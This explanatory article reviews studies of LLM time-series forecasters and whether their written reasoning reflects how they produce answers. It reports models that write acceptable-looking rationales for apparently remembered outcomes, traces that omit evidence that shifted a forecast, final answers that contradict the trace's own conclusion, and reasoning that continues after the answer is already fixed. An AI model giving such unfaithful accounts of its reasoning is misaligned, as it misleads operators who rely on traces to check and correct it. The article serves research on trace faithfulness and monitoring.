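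The study used 2,600 samples from ten public benchmarks, excluding any that overlapped with the systems' available training data. The samples cover six tasks: forecasting, detecting anomalies, recognising patterns, comparing series, diagnosing causes and choosing an action. Each system answered the same questions with the original series and with each of six changes to it.

| Change | What the system receives | For the town |
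|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | The same values in random order | The fourteen values, scrambled |
| Flat | The mean, repeated | 88.9 on every day |
| Noise | Random values with the same mean and spread | Fourteen random draws |
| Swap | A comparable series from another sample | Another town's demand |
| Answer-only | No series | Only the question |
| Zero | Zeros | 0 on every day |

The next table gives the forecast errors as MASE. ChatTS produced no forecasts that the researchers could score.

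| Series supplied | TimeOmni-1 | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.739 | 2.258 | 2.650 |
| Shuffle | 1.929 | 2.287 | 3.001 |
| Flat | 1.321 | 2.106 | 2.604 |
| Noise | 2.060 | 2.260 | 3.291 |
| Swap | 26.848 | 23.380 | 36.109 |
| Answer-only | 17.418 | 38.241 | 38.546 |
| Zero | 7.235 | 12.706 | 13.221 |

The systems did use the series, since removing it multiplied their errors by at least ten, but they seem to have used mainly its general level. Scrambling the order of the values, which destroys every trend and cycle, raised the error by only 1 to 13%. Replacing the history with its mean lowered TimeOmni-1's error by 24%.

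Chen and colleagues found that the flat history moved nearly all forecasts towards that mean. For TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA, this lowered the error more often than it raised it. A model that used the weekly cycle well would become much less accurate with a flat history. For the town, a constant forecast of 88.9 has a MASE of 7.09, compared with 2.88 for copying week 2. On the benchmark, the way TimeOmni-1 used the ups and downs in the history made its forecasts worse on average. A trace that attributes such a forecast to a daily cycle may describe a real cycle, but the cycle didn't improve the forecast.

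### Similar scores with different answers

The comparison between results with and without the series is easiest to interpret on the other five tasks. Each cell shows accuracy in percent with the series, then without it.

| Task | TimeOmni-1 | ChatTS | Time-MQA | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | 60.7, 45.6 | 62.5, 54.4 | 64.9, 45.6 | 70.9, 45.6 |
| Recognising patterns | 60.5, 52.8 | 59.9, 59.2 | 55.1, 44.0 | 58.4, 58.9 |
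| Comparing series | 58.8, 50.9 | 54.9, 46.2 | 46.8, 34.8 | 53.0, 35.6 |
| Diagnosing causes | 33.7, 27.9 | 28.4, 31.4 | 27.2, 19.2 | 33.4, 29.6 |
| Choosing an action | 43.4, 21.1 | 26.1, 26.3 | 26.2, 22.3 | 49.7, 27.4 |

The series influenced ChatTS's answers on pattern recognition without making them noticeably more accurate. When the series was removed, 30.5% of the answers changed, but accuracy barely fell because about 14% went from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. When ChatTS received a flat line instead, its accuracy fell to 23.8%, presumably because it often answered correctly for the flat line and the researchers scored those answers against the original series.

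The anomaly detection scores without a series are even less informative. Three systems labeled every sample normal and ChatTS labeled every sample anomalous, so their accuracies of 45.6% and 54.4% are the shares of normal and anomalous samples.

Chen and colleagues also recalculated the correct answer to comparison questions when changing the series altered that answer. For instance, if both series become flat, neither has the larger range. When the answer changed, ChatTS gave the new one 82.9% of the time and the old one 6.1% of the time. Time-MQA did worst, giving the new answer 50.8% of the time and the old one 18.0%. Most of these cases involved flat lines or zeros, where the new answer is easy to see. When the series came from another sample, the systems found the new answer only 45 to 67% of the time.

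### Errors in the written reasoning

The researchers then checked the reasoning that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL wrote about the original series. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared each claim with the numbers without seeing the correct answer. The data supported only 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims about the series and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. The rest either contradicted the data or could not be checked against it.

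| Requirement for the whole trace | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The data support the stated facts | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| The inferences follow from the stated facts | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| The conclusion matches the final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

The first row is so low partly because a trace counts as right only if every claim in it is right. If each claim had an independent 50% chance of being right, a trace with five claims would pass only about 3% of the time. An independent human annotator agreed with the model's judgements on 95.8% of 240 claims, and on 89 to 98% of whole traces, depending on the requirement.

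In one example, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated that one series had an amplitude of 14 and the other about 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger and answered accordingly. The logic is wrong, but the trace might still be faithful, since the answer follows from the mistake. In another example, the trace put the highest value at the wrong point in the series but still reached the correct option, A, yet the final answer was B.

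The second kind of failure is the clearest evidence of an unfaithful trace, because the trace's conclusion can't explain an answer that differs from it. This failure affected 36% of TimeOmni-1's outputs. But TimeOmni-VL's 92.2% agreement doesn't establish that its traces are faithful, because a model can reach an answer first and then write a matching conclusion.

All four systems build on small models. A current frontier model would probably misread fewer numbers, which would make its reasoning traces more accurate, but researchers would still have to test whether the traces were faithful to how the model produced its forecast.

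### Recall of published data

A model can also get a forecast right because it has already seen the outcome. LLMs train on large parts of the public web, which includes many of the datasets researchers use for testing. *It's TIME* (2026) argues that many of these series were probably in the pretraining data, and that leaks are harder to detect in numbers than in text. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that adding more fields to a benchmark doesn't help if the data still come from published archives.

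LLMs have memorized some economic figures. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes experiments in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked an LLM for specific past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and neither masking nor instructions to respect a date limit prevented this.

A model can give a good explanation for a forecast even when it remembers the outcome. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) told the model Kimi-K2 that the date was 15 May 2005 and the US central bank's interest rate was 3.0%, and gave it figures for growth and inflation. They asked it to forecast the rate a year later, using no other knowledge from after May 2002. Kimi-K2 wrote that the bank usually raises rates in steps of 0.25 points and had eight meetings ahead, so the rate would rise by 2 points to 5.0%. The rate did reach 5.0%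 in May 2006. The arithmetic is sound, but a reader can't tell whether it produced the forecast or justified a remembered number.

To test whether a model uses only the supplied figures, the researchers repeat the same prompt with the forecast date moved beyond the model's release. If it does, its distribution of forecasts should be the same for both dates. None of the models they tested passed, which shows that their forecasts depend on more than the supplied figures. This doesn't prove that a model remembered the exact rate, since it might just associate different periods with different rates.

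A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast, however. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2%. Six of seven modern open models did better than a comparison model trained only on earlier text, so they remembered which years had strong growth. But when the researchers used the models to read central bank documents for real-time growth forecasts, they estimated that this memory reduced the forecast error by only a few percent. With 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only reductions of at least about 9 to 13%.

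*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) reports a similar split between what a model remembered and what it forecast. Given undated economic data for 147 months, gpt-6-luna named the exact month 81% of the time, so leaving out the dates didn't hide the period. Yet when the model misremembered a month's consumer confidence figure, its forecast did not repeat the error. If the forecast had come from memory, it should have done so.

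The surest protection is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does for economic statistics.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Waiting for new outcomes is slow, so researchers often tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction by telling nine LLMs to use only knowledge from before January 2023 when answering about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest were settled after all the models' training data had ended.

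The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked fully, models would have scored equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in scores.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both sets, 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer questions were not simply harder. Questions settled in late 2024 offer another check, because they fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions settled after both models' training periods.

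Asking for written reasoning didn't solve the problem. The three models trained to reason at length had a larger average gap than the other six, 0.097 compared with 0.067, even though their traces looked better. An automated check found no forbidden later knowledge in 98.8% of their traces, compared with 98.2% for the others, and no logical faults in 99.4%, compared with 96.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards both correct answers and compliant-looking text, so models learn to write acceptable arguments for answers they remember. That explanation remains uncertain because there were only three reasoning models and the differences between the traces were so small. It is safer to conclude that a trace without forbidden facts is no evidence that the model didn't use them.

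In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. Its trace began with a rough historical rate of 10 to 20%, but its forecast was 4%. No such ceasefire occurred. There may have been good reasons to go lower, or the model's training data may have included the outcome.

These results apply only partly to numerical forecasts, because a model needs one fact to remember whether a ceasefire happened but can need 96 exact values to remember a forecast horizon. The gap was largest for politics (0.111) and smallest for business figures (0.010), which suggests that models remember widely reported events best. The risk that a model remembers the answer is therefore high for inflation rates and share prices, and lower for the hourly temperature of one electrical transformer, unless the model's training data included that file. In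 either case, reading the trace is a poor way to check whether the model remembered the values.

### Removing and inserting evidence

Researchers can control the news articles in a prompt more easily than a model's memory. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an LLM trained to answer questions about future events, usually from about five articles. The model writes a reasoning trace, an answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

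The researchers removed one article at a time, 1,303 times. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. Across all cases, changes in the trace correlated only weakly (0.22) with changes in the probability.

This measure is fairly crude because it compares words and characters, so it can miss a small change in wording that matters to the argument. Each probability was also an average of only three runs, so some shifts above 5 points may have been due to chance. Those shifts would have had no reason that could appear in the trace.

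The trace was much more likely to mention evidence that influenced the forecast when the researchers had added that evidence themselves. They inserted one fabricated, misleading article into each of 489 prompts. For 81.2% of the questions, the forecast moved with the article and the trace cited it. For 2.5%, the forecast moved but the trace did not mention the article. The false article therefore usually changed the forecast, but a user could usually see from the trace that the model had relied on it.

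Sarfati and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers that estimate from the model's hidden states whether its answer is correct. When the evidence changed, the probe's estimate followed the change in the stated probability much better than the text did, with a correlation of 0.57. The estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of all cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the trace stayed the same. The hidden states therefore contained information about changes that were missing from the text. But the probe outputs a single probability, so an operator could tell that something had changed but not what.

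In a final experiment, the researchers made a larger version of the model answer with an empty reasoning trace. On 67% of questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, and it corrected wrong immediate answers just 4% of the time.

The study covers forecasts of events, but its method would also work for numerical series. Researchers could delete the town's holiday notice and record how much the forecast and the trace each change. The percentages may differ, because a numerical forecaster can also copy from the series' past values, which event questions don't have. The small effect of reasoning resembles the result for Time-R1, which lost little accuracy when trained to answer without a trace.

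### When a model settles on its answer

Studies of other tasks suggest that the timing depends on difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers to track the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B through their reasoning traces. On a general knowledge test, the final answer was often detectable almost from the start, long before it appeared in the text. On multi-step, graduate-level science questions, the internal answer and the text developed more closely together, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so these passages often reflect real uncertainty.

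In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at each reasoning step whether the model had internally committed to the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. Across nine open models and seven tests, the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal answer had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps hardly affected accuracy.

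Reasoning traces tended to improve accuracy most on the tests where they were least accurate about when the model reached its answer, although one planning test accounted for much of that pattern. A trace can therefore help a model reach an answer even if it is a poor record of when that happened.

In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into the traces of a small model that was judging whether requests were safe. The mistakes affected the hidden states only briefly in easy cases, but for several steps in hard ones.

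If forecasting works the same way, a trace about an ordinary Tuesday would mostly describe a number the network had already found by continuing the weekly pattern. A trace about a holiday on which half the factories stay open would be more likely to affect the forecast, because the network has to combine several facts. Researchers could test this by asking for all seven values before the trace begins and again after each sentence, and noting when Wednesday's forecast drops. If the forecast is already 52 before the first sentence, the trace did not produce it.

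### Reasoning in hidden states

Writing the steps down may cause errors. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lapras*, argue that a model loses information when it describes a continuous signal in words, and that later steps build on the faulty description. They stopped a model's trace after each sentence and asked for an answer, then did the same with reference traces. By the end of the sentences describing the signal, accuracy was lower with the model's own trace than with the reference trace, by 22 percentage points on one task and 17 on another. Later reasoning didn't close the gap. Some gap was to be expected, because the reference traces presumably pointed towards the right answers.

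Their method, Lapras, trains a model to do its intermediate reasoning without words. The input $S_0$ contains the question, the encoded series and a marker that starts the process. At each step, the network $f$ produces a hidden state, and a small network $\pi$ converts it into a form that the model can read as its next input:

$$z_k = f(S_{k-1}), \qquad S_k = [S_{k-1};\ \pi(z_k)]$$

After six such steps, the model writes only its answer. During training, the same network also learns from written reasoning, and its hidden states just before the answer have to match across the two versions.

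Chen and colleagues tested Lapras with four models on questions about heart recordings, sleep stages, physical activity, engine faults and alternative scenarios. All of these tasks involve classification, not forecasting. The table gives average F1 scores in percent, which here weight every answer category equally.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Lapras |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS-7B | 63.5 | 57.7 | 68.5 |
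| OpenTSLM-1B | 49.4 | 52.9 | 59.3 |
| SLIP-1B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| ITFormer-0.5B | 44.5 | 44.2 | 44.0 |

Written reasoning did worse than a direct answer for three of the four models. Lapras beat written reasoning by up to 10.8 points while generating up to 23.9 times fewer tokens, though it didn't help the smallest model. With SLIP-1B, using six hidden steps instead of one raised average accuracy from 64.8% to 68.4%, mostly because of gains on questions about alternative scenarios.

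Users of Lapras have no reasoning trace to read by default. The researchers show that the model's usual output layer can turn its hidden steps into readable phrases, and argue that this preserves interpretability. But they show this only with selected examples, and the phrases, like an ordinary trace, could be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. To test whether they do, researchers would have to alter a hidden step and check whether the answer changes as the decoded phrase implies.

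### Uses of an imperfect trace

A trace can be useful without being completely faithful. Errors in CastReasoner's traces made its forecasts worse, so the written steps had some influence. A trace can also reveal what a model relied on, as the fabricated articles show. An operator who reads "Wednesday is a public holiday" can correct the forecast immediately if the town's holiday is actually on Thursday. Chronos-2 would output only the number 52, which wouldn't reveal such a mistake.

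Even an unfaithful trace can contain a good argument. If offices will close and last Sunday's demand was 52, an operator has sound reasons to believe this particular forecast of about 52, however the model produced it.

The written reasons don't show how the model will behave next time. To predict that, the operator needs to know what the forecast depends on. If the factories stay open on the next holiday, a model that applied the rule about closed workplaces should forecast a smaller drop, while one that copied the last number would not adjust. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the model with "factories stay open" added to the notice and see whether Wednesday's forecast rises.
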